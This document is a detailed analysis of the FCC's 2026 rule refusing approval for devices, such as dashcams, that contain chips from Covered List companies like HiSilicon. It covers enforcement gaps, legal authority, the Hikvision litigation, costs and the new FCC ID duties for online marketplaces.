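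A competitor's complaint seems less likely to have exposed the dashcam or the transmitter. Photographs of a device's interior normally become public only after approval, and the FCC apparently acted within nine days of the applications. The laboratory or someone at the manufacturer could still have tipped off the FCC.

The April order also called for a consolidated list of prohibited entities to help TCBs screen applicants. *Covered List Roundup* still found no central list for components in late October, so either the FCC had not finished its list or the list covers only applicants. Without a central list for components, a TCB could overlook an obscure Huawei affiliate as easily as a manufacturer could.

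### Parts the manufacturer doesn't know about

A dashcam company almost certainly knows who made its main processor, because its engineers have to write software for that chip. It may know much less about the smaller chips. If it buys a finished Wi-Fi module or a display with its own control board, it relies on the supplier to say whose chips are inside, and the supplier may consider that a trade secret. The manufacturer may also switch suppliers during production. The shortage of memory and camera processors in 2026 gave companies more reason to do so.

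Many electronics brands buy finished products, such as cameras, from a factory instead of designing them, and sell them under their own name. This practice is called white labelling. These brands depend on the factory for everything they tell the FCC about the parts.

The FCC's rules make relabelling easy. Two products with identical circuits and radio characteristics can share one FCC ID under different model names. A second company can also get its own FCC ID for the same device without new tests. In that case, the FCC receives no statement connecting the two companies, and if it finds a problem in one product, it has no quick way to find the others.

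The FCC cites Eken's doorbell cameras as an example of companies using this procedure to evade enforcement. In February 2024, security researchers revealed flaws that let hackers watch video from the cameras, which shops sold under several brand names. Within weeks, a company called Converge Beauty had obtained new FCC IDs for cameras identical to Eken's. It didn't need to submit new test reports, and Eken employees had signed the filing.

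Somebody could also relabel a chip by printing another company's name on it or selling it inside a module under a new brand. The FCC asked in July whether a white-label market for components exists, so it evidently doesn't know how common relabeling is. The component rule would still cover a HiSilicon chip sold under another name, but a reviewer with only photographs could easily miss it.

### Devices that nobody outside the company reviews

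The SDoC route has a larger gap. A dashcam that records only to a memory card can use this route, so no TCB sees photographs of its chips, even if the component rule bars the device. The FCC also has no list of these products from which to choose some to inspect.

The gap may extend to cameras with Wi-Fi, if they contain approved radio modules and their makers use SDoC for the remaining electronics. The FCC noted this problem with some routers, which may be able to avoid its approval process altogether by using previously approved modules. A dashcam maker could do the same by combining an unlisted company's module with a HiSilicon processor. The dashcam would still be illegal if the component rule covers it, but no outside reviewer would have to check the processor before the dashcam went on sale.

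This may have affected which devices the FCC caught. Its two refusals are weak evidence of how many devices with HiSilicon chips reached the market through SDoC after 13 October.

### The argument over tracing parts

Hikvision told the FCC that tracing the origin of components would be unworkable, and cited similar objections from ITI, CTIA, Garmin and USTelecom, a trade group for telecommunications companies. Hikvision has an interest in opposing the rule, which discourages other companies from buying its parts, but the companies it cited would have to do the tracing.

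The FCC answered that the rule concerns only logic-bearing parts from companies on the Covered List. It added that hardware bills of materials, which list the physical parts in a device and who made each one, are already common in managing supply-chain risks.

The limit to listed companies helps less than it seems to, because a manufacturer has to know who produced every chip in a device to say truthfully that none came from HiSilicon. If it has identified the producers of 95 per cent of the chips, the other 5 per cent could still include a HiSilicon chip.

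The evidence that such lists are common is also thin. The FCC pointed to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, but that guidance recommends the lists and doesn't show how many companies keep them. The FCC also quoted *Comparing Bills of Materials* (2024), by Lucas Tate and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who wrote that the lists had "been gaining traction", but that doesn't necessarily mean they are common yet.

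The FCC's other examples were about software. It cited a 2021 article by Seth Carmody and colleagues on how financial companies had adopted software bills of materials, which list the programs and code libraries in a product. It also noted that the Food and Drug Administration requires them for certain medical devices. A program can generate much of a software list by scanning the code, but there is no equally easy way to find out who designed every chip on a circuit board.

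*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives a history that supports both sides. Manufacturers have used parts lists for about a century, including carmakers in the 1920s and 1930s. But the first version of a standard format for software lists appeared in 2011, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA introduced its framework for hardware lists only in September 2023. An ordinary parts list helps a factory order and assemble components. It may name a module's seller without naming the companies whose chips are in it.

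Zhang and colleagues also cite a World Economic Forum report in which 54 per cent of large organisations named poor visibility into component dependencies as a key cause of cyber incidents. The figure covers software and cloud services as well as hardware, so it doesn't measure how complete hardware lists are. But it suggests that many large organisations lack the knowledge the FCC expects of device makers. The survey concludes that gaps in current frameworks limit how usable and reliable the lists are.

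Even a complete list describes only what the manufacturer meant to build. Jones and Tate (2023) argue in *Visualizing Comparisons of Bills of Materials* that methods for comparing lists matter as much as methods for creating them. One of their questions is whether newly arrived equipment matches earlier information about it. For the FCC, answering this would mean opening some devices and comparing their chips with the list.

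The FCC estimated that about half of the equipment submitted for approval already meets its proposed requirements for hardware and software lists. It gave no source and asked for better figures. If the estimate is right, applicants would still have to create lists for the other half.

Hikvision's objection is overstated for the current component rule. A dashcam contains hundreds of parts, but the rule ignores most of them, such as resistors and capacitors. Its maker can identify the processor, memory, radio and other main chips with moderate effort. The objection is much more convincing for chips deep inside modules bought from suppliers, or if a company had to trace every part.

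### What the FCC wants to require

The FCC proposed or asked about several ways to learn more in the second half of its July document. They would not all help it find a HiSilicon chip in a dashcam:

| Measure | What the FCC would gain | Effect on a dashcam with a HiSilicon chip |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software bills of materials | A signed list of parts, producers and places of production | Would reveal the chip if the list was complete and honest |
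| Register of SDoC devices | A public record and number for each device | Would make the dashcam easier to find and inspect |
| Wider use of certification | Outside review of all drones, critical drone components and routers | None, because dashcams are not among these products |
| Disclosure of relabelled products | Names of the producers, brands and identical models | Could connect the dashcam to others with the same chip |
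| A modern database | Better searching and sharing of records | Could help investigators compare products |

The full version of the parts list would require applicants for certification to name the producer of every component, say where it was made, and give the percentage of the component value that came from each country. They would have to report any change within 30 days. The FCC had described checking a supply chain as a "one-time compliance cost" when it defended the component rule, but keeping this list up to date would be a continuing cost.

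The FCC estimated the cost of a hardware list at up to $10,000 for each device. If half of all devices already have one, the cost for every 10,000 new devices would be:

5,000 × $10,000 = $50 million

The software lists would cost up to $5,000 for each existing program, though the FCC thinks companies can produce them for new software at almost no cost.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objects that mandatory hardware lists could expose trade secrets and would heavily burden companies with complex supply chains. It would rather let companies certify that they follow a framework for managing supply-chain risks. The concern about secrets is reasonable. The FCC compared the lists to ingredient labels and asked whether they would help inform consumers, which suggests that it might publish them. It could address most of that concern by keeping the lists confidential. The association's alternative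 would leave the FCC relying on a general promise, with no named parts to check.

The FCC's own cost analysis is also a reason not to require a list of every component. The FCC rejected a ban on all components from listed companies partly because companies would have to trace "thousands of inputs", and a full list would require the same tracing. The FCC asked about limiting the lists to logic-bearing parts or to a few critical ones such as semiconductors, or requiring them only for higher-risk equipment. A list of the digital chips in each device would be enough to enforce the component rule and much cheaper to keep accurate.

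The SDoC register would reverse a 1996 decision, in which the FCC saw no benefit in making suppliers file information as long as competent laboratories tested the products properly. The FCC now says it can't assume they do, because in the past year it has acted to remove 28 entities from the approval system for misconduct or security reasons. But it left open whether the register would cover every SDoC device and whether suppliers would have to file a parts list. Without a parts list, the FCC couldn't use a dashcam's entry in the register to identify whose chip is inside.

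On relabelling, the FCC asked whether applicants should sign a list of every company that produced the device and disclose all products they know to be electrically identical. It also asked whether to limit the shortcuts that Converge Beauty used. A database of parts lists could also flag cameras for an investigator if supposedly unrelated brands had nearly the same list.

The plans for that database are the least developed. In 2024, Connor Healy of IPVM urged the FCC to modernise its records so the public could make better use of them. The FCC responded by asking what features a new system should have, but it did not propose a design or a date.

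None of these measures was in force when the FCC blocked the dashcam and the transmitter. The agency does not appear to have adopted any of them by early December 2026, more than two months after the comment period ended. It adopted the component rule about nine months after asking about logic-bearing parts, and at that pace it would decide on the new proposals in spring 2027.

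## Does the law let the FCC refuse a device because of its chips?

The FCC probably can refuse a device because of its chips, but the component rule has a weaker legal basis than the ban on Huawei's own equipment. Congress ordered the FCC to stop approving equipment on the Covered List. It gave no such order about another company's dashcam that contains a listed company's chip, so the FCC relies mainly on its general power over radio devices.

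### From listed equipment to parts

In July, the FCC justified the rule as "generally consistent" with the Secure Networks Act and the Secure Equipment Act, and claimed independent authority for it under the Communications Act. It cited the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law on wiretaps, as extra support.

| Provision | What Congress enacted | How the FCC applies it to parts |
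|---|---|---|
| Secure Networks Act, section 2 | The FCC must list equipment that one of four sources finds to be an unacceptable risk | A device with a listed company's chip poses essentially the same risk |
| Secure Equipment Act, section 2 | The FCC must stop approving equipment on that list | Refusing such a device prevents the harm Congress had in mind |
| Communications Act, section 302(a) | The FCC may make reasonable rules "governing the interference potential of devices", consistent with the public interest | The public interest includes national security |
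| Communications Act, section 303(e) | The FCC regulates radio apparatus "with respect to its external effects" and its emissions | External effects include effects on national security |
| Communications Act, section 303(g) | The FCC encourages "the larger and more effective use of radio" | Effective use means guarding against dangerous devices |
| CALEA, section 105 | Phone companies must prevent unauthorised interception on their switching premises | Safer devices help them do so |

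"Generally consistent" is a modest claim, but the FCC could hardly have made a stronger one. Only the four outside sources can put equipment on the Covered List, and the FCC decided without needing their agreement that a Huawei chip makes another company's dashcam about as dangerous as a Huawei dashcam.

The FCC could argue that Congress knew about components when it passed the Secure Equipment Act, because the 2021 proposal that Congress cited by docket number mentioned them. But that passage concerned components that were themselves covered equipment, and Congress required the FCC to refuse only equipment on the list. The act does not forbid the FCC to go further, however. Congress restricted what that first set of rules could do about existing approvals, and it could have added a similar restriction on components.

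### Does the power over radio devices include national security?

The component rule depends mostly on section 302, whose meaning Hikvision and the FCC are disputing in a case about a different rule. Hikvision argues that the FCC may base its decisions about devices only on radio interference. The FCC replies in its *Brief for Respondents* (2026), filed jointly with the Department of Justice, that the words "interference potential" only identify which devices it may regulate. The FCC says that once a device can emit enough energy to interfere with radio, the agency may adopt any reasonable rule for that device that serves the public interest.

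Hikvision's reading of that sentence is more natural. Congress authorised rules governing the interference potential of devices, which isn't quite the same as rules governing devices that have interference potential. A HiSilicon chip causes no more radio interference than an American chip of the same design would.

The FCC has better support in past court decisions. In a 1943 case about broadcasting networks, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that section 303 limits the agency to technical and engineering problems. In four decisions between 2021 and 2024, appeals courts accepted national security as part of the "public interest" that the FCC must protect. But those four cases concerned subsidies and Chinese phone companies' permission to operate in the United States, not device approvals.

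The two sides also disagree about why Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act. Hikvision says the act would have been pointless if the FCC already had the power to refuse equipment on security grounds. The FCC answers that Congress sometimes confirms an existing power to remove doubt. It points out that Congress wrote the FCC's subsidy ban into the Secure Networks Act, yet an appeals court found that the FCC had the power to adopt the ban without that law.

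This disagreement matters more for the dashcam than for Hikvision's own cameras, which are on the list. If the act gave the FCC a new power, that power covers only listed equipment, and the component rule would lose its main legal support.

One of the FCC's arguments might hold even under Hikvision's reading of the law. The agency fears that a compromised chip could cause power spikes, which are a form of interference. But it gave no example of a chipmaker causing such spikes, and the risk of them doesn't explain a rule aimed largely at spying.

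The other provisions add less support for the FCC's authority. Congress used the phrase "external effects" alongside the purity and sharpness of a station's emissions, which suggests physical effects, though the phrase alone could include almost anything. CALEA concerns interception on a phone company's premises, so it is a poor fit for a dashcam.

A dashcam that only records to a memory card raises a further problem. In a 2005 case brought by the American Library Association, the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that the FCC couldn't regulate what consumer electronics do when they aren't communicating. The FCC rule at issue concerned video recorders replaying or redistributing programmes they had already received. The FCC says the bans are different because it is now regulating the import and sale of devices that emit radio energy. That distinction is reasonable, and it covers the offline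 dashcam's stray emissions, but it leaves a rather weak link between the FCC's power and its reason for using it.

The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has the authority it claims, though they may still consider the agency's view. Judges remain reluctant to overrule the government on national security, so the FCC seems more likely than not to win. But a judge who starts from the words of section 302 could reasonably decide against it.

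### CTIA's objection

CTIA proposed limiting the rule to components that handle users' data, arguing that Congress was concerned with that kind of equipment in both section 889 and the Secure Networks Act.

The FCC replied that the Secure Networks Act lists three capabilities, and that equipment needs only one of them to meet the Act's test. A chip that never handles data could still meet the third, "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk".

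The FCC is right on the plain wording, because Congress joined the three tests with "or". CTIA's proposal would leave out even the second test, which covers the remote disruption of a network. CTIA's best counterargument is that courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before it. If the third test covers every unacceptable risk, the first two are redundant.

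Even so, the FCC's reply answers only part of the objection. The third test describes the risks that can put equipment on the list, but it doesn't let the FCC decide by itself that a particular device poses one of them. The agency still needs authority from the Communications Act to make that decision.

Communications Litigation Today's *Hikvision, Dahua, Government Make Final 'Covered List' Arguments at D.C. Circuit* (2023) reports a related argument from the camera companies Hikvision and Dahua. They said the Secure Networks Act protects equipment essential to broadband networks, "not equipment used to create content sent over those networks". This argument would help a dashcam maker more, because a dashcam mainly creates content. The court decided the case without ruling on this argument.

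### What the court decided in 2024

Hikvision and Dahua challenged the FCC's 2022 order, which stopped approvals of their equipment. In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), Judge Pan wrote for a D.C. Circuit panel that the companies could no longer dispute their place on the Covered List, because Congress had ratified the existing list when it passed the Secure Equipment Act.

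The court inferred this from what Congress knew in November 2021. The list was public and already included both companies' equipment. The FCC's proposal, which Congress identified by docket number, and a memo by congressional committee staff both named the companies as targets of the ban. Even if the FCC had been wrong to list their equipment, Congress had since approved the listing.

The ruling protects the ban on Huawei's own equipment because Huawei was on the same list. It gives much less protection to the component rule, which the FCC adopted almost five years after Congress acted. The court also declined to say whether the FCC had interpreted the Secure Networks Act correctly. The FCC now concedes that the decision "did not directly speak to the statutory authority issue", but argues that the judges must have accepted its authority to uphold the ban.

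Hikvision and Dahua won their challenge to the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure". Their listing covers cameras used to guard such infrastructure, which the FCC had defined to include anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions, such as supplying water. The court accepted the government documents from which the FCC took those categories, but found that the agency hadn't justified the words "connected to". The companies argued that the definition could include coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners, and the FCC didn't rebut this. At the hearing, the agency's lawyer couldn't name any infrastructure that would fall outside the definition.

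The court also thought the definition too vague to be workable, because the companies couldn't easily write their compliance plans without knowing what counts.

In July 2026, the FCC adopted the USA PATRIOT Act's definition. This definition should be easier to defend, because the two companies conceded during the earlier case that it might be appropriate. Any new dispute is more likely to concern the FCC's guidance, which still refers to the 16 sectors. The change doesn't affect a dashcam with a HiSilicon chip, because Huawei's listing isn't limited by use.

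The component rule could have the same problem as the old definition, even if a court accepts that the FCC has the power to make it. An agency must reasonably explain why its rule extends as far as it does. The FCC has explained fairly well why a camera's main processor matters, but much less well why a minor chip would make the same camera as risky as a Huawei product.

### Hikvision's second case

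Hikvision's US subsidiary went back to the D.C. Circuit on 3 December 2025, in case No. 25-1274. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the company accused the FCC of exceeding its authority in the October 2025 order. Dahua didn't join this time. Motorola Solutions, an American maker of radios and security cameras, intervened on the FCC's side.

Hikvision challenges only the procedure for stopping the import and sale of models the FCC has already approved. It doesn't challenge the ban on devices with listed companies' radio modules, the precursor to the component rule. The company argued in June that Congress never gave the FCC the power to pull authorized equipment off the market (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*).

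The FCC argues first that Hikvision sued too early. The October order created a procedure but didn't restrict any of the company's products, so the agency says Hikvision had suffered no injury that would entitle it to sue. The FCC used the procedure in June 2026, but it says the injury had to exist when the company filed its case.

The judges heard the case on 6 October 2026, a week before the component rule took effect, and "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. The effect on the component rule will depend on the court's reasoning as well as on who wins:

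| Possible ruling | Effect on the component rule |
|---|---|
| Hikvision sued too early | None, because the court wouldn't reach the question of authority |
| The Secure Equipment Act supports limits on existing approvals | Limited support, because the act concerns listed equipment |
| Sections 302 and 303 allow decisions based on national security | Strong support |
| The FCC has no power to restrict existing approvals | Little, because the component rule applies to new approvals |
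| The FCC may consider only interference | Loss of the rule's main legal basis |

The FCC argues that the last outcome couldn't be limited to existing approvals, because Hikvision's reading of section 302 would apply equally to new ones. The ban on listed equipment would survive because Congress ordered it, but the component rule lacks that protection.

The FCC told the court that the Secure Equipment Act is enough to settle the case, so the judges needn't decide what sections 302 and 303 mean. If they agree, the FCC could win without a ruling on whether the component rule is lawful.

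### What a refused applicant can do

The dashcam's maker can replace the chip and apply again, which is probably quicker than any appeal. The maker can't use the Conditional Approvals that exempt some foreign-made drones and routers, because those approvals apply to products listed because of where they are produced.

Under the Communications Act, a company generally has to ask the FCC's commissioners to review a staff decision before it can challenge that decision in court. The *Covered List Roundup* attributes the October decisions to the Office of Engineering and Technology, so a device's maker could ask for that review or ask the office to reconsider. Both requests are normally due within 30 days, which for the October refusals probably meant late November.

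Two Chinese drone makers tried these routes after FCC staff listed their products in December 2025. DJI asked for reconsideration, and Autel applied for review. A court filing by DJI (2026) cites the FCC notice, issued only in March, that set out the procedure for both requests. DJI had already taken the staff decision directly to a federal appeals court in February with its *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026).

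A company can also go to court if the FCC doesn't act on its application. Communications Daily's *Hikvision Asks D.C. Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests* (2025) describes Hikvision's attempt to make the agency process its applications. Such an order wouldn't require the FCC to approve them.

Anyone challenging the July order directly had to petition an appeals court within 60 days of the order's publication in the Federal Register. The rule took effect 30 days after publication, so the deadline probably fell in mid-November. It's unclear whether anyone filed in time. A refused applicant could still challenge the rule later, because courts let a company contest a regulation's validity when the agency applies it to that company. The FCC acknowledges this possibility for Hikvision.

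The maker could also ask for a waiver. The FCC can generally waive its own rules for good reason, and its Office of Engineering and Technology has let companies change the hardware of some foreign-made routers and a robot that were already approved. The Secure Equipment Act stops the FCC from approving a dashcam that Huawei produced, but the ban on another company's dashcam with a Huawei chip is the FCC's own rule. The agency could therefore make an exception, though it seems unlikely to make one for a product that its chairman has called an obvious risk to the nation.

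## What changes for manufacturers, sellers and owners?

Anyone who owns a dashcam with a HiSilicon chip can keep using it, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC approved before 13 October 2026. The component rule mainly affects companies planning new models, which will need a different processor for the US market. The same July order also requires online marketplaces to show FCC IDs in many of their listings from 2027.

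### Devices people already own

The FCC left approved devices alone in the July order, and it has not asked anyone to return or register a dashcam.

It is less certain whether manufacturers may still update the software on older devices. The FCC treats some updates to an approved device as "permissive changes", which a manufacturer can often make without filing anything. The July order's inconsistent wording on modifications affects these updates too. Read literally, one passage bars any change to an older dashcam with a HiSilicon chip, because the FCC would refuse the same dashcam today. Under another passage, the FCC would object only if the change itself turned a device into covered equipment, which a security patch doesn't do. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would prevent anyone from repairing cameras people already own.

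The drone maker DJI had warned the FCC that a ban on updates would make existing products less safe. MEMA, a trade group for vehicle suppliers, wanted a clear exception for over-the-air vehicle updates. The FCC answered that it could grant waivers. Its waivers for software updates run until January 2029, but they cover foreign-made drones, drone components and routers, not dashcams. The FCC has proposed a permanent exception for updates that protect consumers. As drafted, the exception applies to "covered equipment", so it might not cover a dashcam that merely contains a Huawei chip.

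### The import ban of 26 June 2026

The FCC can use a separate procedure, which it created in October 2025, to stop the import and sale of models it has already approved. It first used this procedure against older products from companies on the Covered List.

Before imposing a ban, FCC staff must publish a notice identifying the equipment and allow at least 30 days for comments. They must also consider the public interest, giving particular weight to the finding that put the equipment on the list. A ban leaves the equipment's authorization in place, so owners can still use what they have legally bought. In this case, the staff published their notice on 27 March and decided on 26 June. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, Reuters reported that the ban would take effect in July.

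The ban applies to equipment added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier. For Huawei and ZTE, it covers all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. For Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, the notice that imposed the ban (FCC Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology, 2026) limits it to the uses named in their listings. A shop can therefore still import an older Hikvision camera and sell it for a home, but not for a police station. FCC staff suspended the ban on cameras used to guard critical infrastructure until a new definition of that term took effect. The commissioners adopted one in July.

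FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) overstates the ban by describing it as covering virtually all equipment from the listed companies and by saying that the FCC revoked their approvals.

Small dealers warned the FCC about their potential losses. Russell Electric & Security Services reported $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and said the brand provided all of its revenue. Another commenter, Tony Loun, reported $500,000 of inventory. The FCC replied that such losses did not outweigh national security. It rejected a phased start because importers could have used the time to flood the market. It also refused to exempt spare parts, which Hytera had requested for customers with existing radio systems. The dealers' losses may be smaller than they feared, because they can still sell Hikvision cameras for uses the listing doesn't cover.

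| Device | Can owners use it? | Can companies import and sell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Older approved Huawei or ZTE equipment | Yes | No, since the June ban took effect |
| Older approved Hikvision, Dahua or Hytera equipment | Yes | Only for uses outside the listing |
| Another brand's dashcam with a HiSilicon chip, approved before 13 October 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| A new dashcam of the kind the FCC refused in October | No approved units exist | No |

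The FCC probably can't use the June procedure against the dashcam in the third row, because the procedure applies only to covered equipment and that dashcam isn't covered. The FCC could stop sales of the older models only if the commissioners widened the procedure or one of the four outside sources made a determination that included those models.

DroneXL warns that the 2024 cutoff was the FCC's choice, and that the agency could extend the ban to approved DJI drones after another notice and comment period. Moving the date would not be enough to ban the dashcam, which isn't on the list.

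The rules are less clear for an older product with a Huawei radio module. The FCC regards the module itself as covered equipment, so a company that imports the finished product arguably imports the module too. The FCC did not discuss such products in its June notice. Whether the whole procedure survives also depends on Hikvision's court case against it.

### Replacing the chip

A manufacturer that replaces a HiSilicon processor with another company's chip usually has to design a new circuit board, because the new chip will have different connections and may need different memory and supply voltages.

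Then they have to adapt the software to the new supplier's drivers. A dashcam's program relies on HiSilicon's drivers to control the image sensor, compress the video and run the neural networks. Engineers also have to readjust the picture for colour, noise and low light, and convert any face or vehicle detector to run on the new NPU. The conversion can change the detector's results, so they have to check that it still works well.

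The new board will give off different stray emissions, so a laboratory has to test it. If the manufacturer keeps the same approved Wi-Fi module, it can often rely on the module's existing radio tests. If the FCC refused the original dashcam, the manufacturer then has to submit a new application. The 2026 shortage of camera processors could delay these steps if the preferred replacement is hard to buy.

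The cost per camera depends mostly on how many the company sells. Suppose the redesign and tests cost $250,000. A company that sells 50,000 cameras would pay $5 for each:

$250,000 ÷ 50,000 = $5

A company that sells 2,000 devices would pay $125 for each, which could be more than its profit. It might leave the US market instead.

Companies with an approved model can reduce the cost of switching by waiting until their next planned board redesign. A company that had almost finished a new model in October was in a much worse position, unless its application was already pending.

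### The FCC's estimate of costs and benefits

The FCC estimated the one-time cost of the July order at no more than $300 million and the yearly cost at less than $40 million. Neither figure includes the cost of replacing chips.

The one-time figure is the cost of showing FCC IDs online. The FCC assumed that each of 1,500 marketplaces would spend about $191,333 on programming, testing, legal work and training:

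1,500 × $191,333 ≈ $287 million

The yearly cost to sellers would be about $37 million, based on the FCC's estimate that 426,420 of them would each update ten listings, at ten minutes per listing and $51.58 an hour.

The FCC described the cost of the component rule but did not put a figure on it. It expected most of the cost to come from redesigns by a "narrow subset of firms", and said it was unclear which firms those were. If 400 designs were affected and each redesign cost $250,000, the redesigns would add $100 million, a third of the FCC's one-time estimate. The actual number of affected designs could be much lower or higher, so the rule's cost is unknown.

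The FCC's evidence that few firms are affected is weak. It cited a list of leading makers of optical transceivers, which are parts for fibre-optic cables, and a ranking of countries by chip exports to the United States. A HiSilicon processor usually arrives inside a finished camera, so chip export figures wouldn't include it. The FCC's better reason is that many manufacturers had already moved away from these suppliers because of the restrictions on government purchasing.

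The benefits are even harder to estimate. The FCC said they could exceed $1 billion a year but left the quantified part of its table blank. It argued that preventing 1 per cent of malicious cyber activity would save hundreds of millions of dollars, citing a White House estimate that such activity cost the economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. One per cent of that is $570 million to $1.09 billion. But the estimate covers every kind of attack, including stolen passwords and ransomware, and the FCC gave no reason to think the component rule would prevent 1 per cent of them. If listed companies' chips are as rare in American products as the FCC says, removing them would also prevent less harm.

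When manufacturers object to paying, the FCC can reasonably argue that they are better placed than buyers to bear the cost of avoiding risky chips, because manufacturers choose the chips in a camera and buyers can't inspect them. That supports making manufacturers pay, but it doesn't show that the benefit exceeds the cost.

Industry estimates are much higher, but they mostly concern other restrictions. CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, published an analysis by its own research centre in September. Project DisCo, CCIA's policy blog, gives the part that comes from restrictions on where products are made:

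| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | Showing FCC IDs in online listings | $475 million to $489 million |
| CCIA | All the FCC's Covered List actions in 2026 | $5.3 billion |
| Project DisCo | Restrictions based on place of manufacture | About $4.4 billion |
| CCIA | The 2026 actions and the FCC's further proposals | About $7.7 billion |

The $4.4 billion appears to be part of the $5.3 billion, which would leave about $0.9 billion for everything else, including the component rule. CCIA mainly objects that the FCC restricts products "just because they were made outside the United States". That objection doesn't apply to the component rule, which depends on who produced a chip. CCIA asked for rules that focus on foreign adversaries, and the component rule is closer to that than the bans on foreign routers and drones are.

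### What online marketplaces must do

Since 1979 the FCC has required a certified device to carry its FCC ID where a purchaser can see it. Buyers can check the ID in a shop, but online sales made up about 73 per cent of US consumer electronics revenue in 2023. The July order therefore requires marketplaces to display the ID in the listing.

The duty depends on whether the marketplace handles the product. If it sells the dashcam itself, or stores or ships it for another seller, it must show the correct ID for that dashcam. The FCC gave marketplaces 180 days from the order's publication in the Federal Register to prepare for this, or until about March 2027. If the marketplace never handles the dashcam, it only has to check that the ID exists in the FCC's database and make the seller certify that it is accurate. That duty starts after 270 days, in about June 2027. (The FCC's August corrections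 set fixed dates for some of the marketplace duties.)

The FCC exempted several kinds of listing:

- used devices
- listings by small sellers, meaning those below the threshold of 200 sales and $5,000 in a year that an existing consumer law uses
- listings from before the start date, until someone changes more than the price or layout
- devices approved through the SDoC route, which have no FCC ID

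Most of these exemptions came from objections to the FCC's draft. eBay said that 40 per cent of its sales were used or refurbished goods and asked for 12 to 18 months to prepare. It also wanted protection for marketplaces that reasonably relied on what sellers told them. The FCC exempted used goods but refused to guarantee that protection, saying only that it was unlikely to pursue a marketplace that had taken reasonable care.

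The National Retail Federation and other groups wanted 24 months and said platforms had no "meaningful way to confidently assess FCC rule compliance" for millions of products. They also argued that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what others post, barred the FCC from holding a marketplace responsible for a seller's listing. The FCC answered that a marketplace that has to verify an ID helps supply that ID. That argument is more convincing when the marketplace has the dashcam in its warehouse than when it only repeats the ID the seller gave it.

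The FCC answered the practical objection by pointing to Operation Clean Carts, a voluntary campaign it had started with large platforms in 2025. The retail groups had praised the campaign for removing millions of illegal listings. By July 2026 it had removed more than four million devices, according to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Proposes to Strengthen Rules Governing Dangerous Gear* (2026), though the figure presumably counts listings rather than physical products. The FCC concluded that platforms could check compliance. But finding listings that are clearly illegal is easier than confirming that every other listing is legal. CCIA had told the FCC that a marketplace could confirm that an ID existed but had no reliable way to match IDs to products on a large scale. The FCC partly accepted this when it set the lighter duty for products a marketplace never handles.

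Showing the FCC ID will do little to stop people from buying devices with HiSilicon chips. An approved dashcam with such a chip has a valid ID, and a dashcam without a radio may not have an ID. A buyer could use the ID to look up photographs of the circuit board, if the FCC has made them public, and try to read the name on the chip.

### Proposals for time limits and faster revocation

FCC certifications currently don't expire. In July the FCC asked whether every new authorization should expire, perhaps after ten years, and whether companies could renew it automatically. Equipment on the Covered List could not get a renewal. The FCC said the change would be "prospective", so it probably wouldn't affect dashcams that already have approval, and few companies sell the same dashcam for ten years anyway.

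Another part of the proposal could affect owners more. The FCC asked whether an expired authorization should stop only sales or also "continued operation". If it stopped both, people could eventually have to give up products that still worked.

The June ban did not affect owners' rights because the authorizations remained in force, but revoking an authorization could also end the right to operate the device. The FCC proposed extending its faster revocation procedure to all wilful false statements. That change would probably not affect a company that had honestly declared a HiSilicon chip before October. The FCC also asked about using the faster procedure for every revocation that involves covered equipment, and about dropping the hearing in other cases.

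Both ideas were still proposals in early December 2026.

### Security and industrial policy

The component rule is one of the narrower ways the government now uses the Covered List, which has grown from particular suppliers to whole categories of foreign technology. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats that growth as a matter of economic policy and supply chains as well as national security. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman et al., 2026), a law firm's alert, goes further and calls the FCC the leading edge of "security-driven industrial policy". According to the alert, the list appeals to officials because it works fast and is hard for courts to undo.

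A change to the ban on foreign power inverters supports their view. In August the Department of War exempted inverters that qualify for a tax credit for domestic production. It reasoned, as quoted by the FCC (2026), that Congress and the President had decided to regard these inverters as domestically produced. That is a reason to support a manufacturer, but it has little bearing on whether someone could tamper with the inverter.

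FDD argues that the wider use of the list is necessary because older equipment from listed companies is often functionally identical to the models the FCC already refuses, so leaving it on sale preserves the same weaknesses. It also wants the FCC to stop listed companies from providing telecommunications services in the United States without a specific licence, and to bar American carriers from connecting with them.

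In its comment on the component rule, FDD (2025) saw the uncertainty created by broad bans as an advantage, because American companies would drop listed suppliers early for fear of the next restriction. This could work for a dashcam maker choosing between HiSilicon and an unlisted competitor. It works less well when a company can't tell which supplier will be listed next, since it may pay for a new board and new software and then find that the replacement chip is on the list too.
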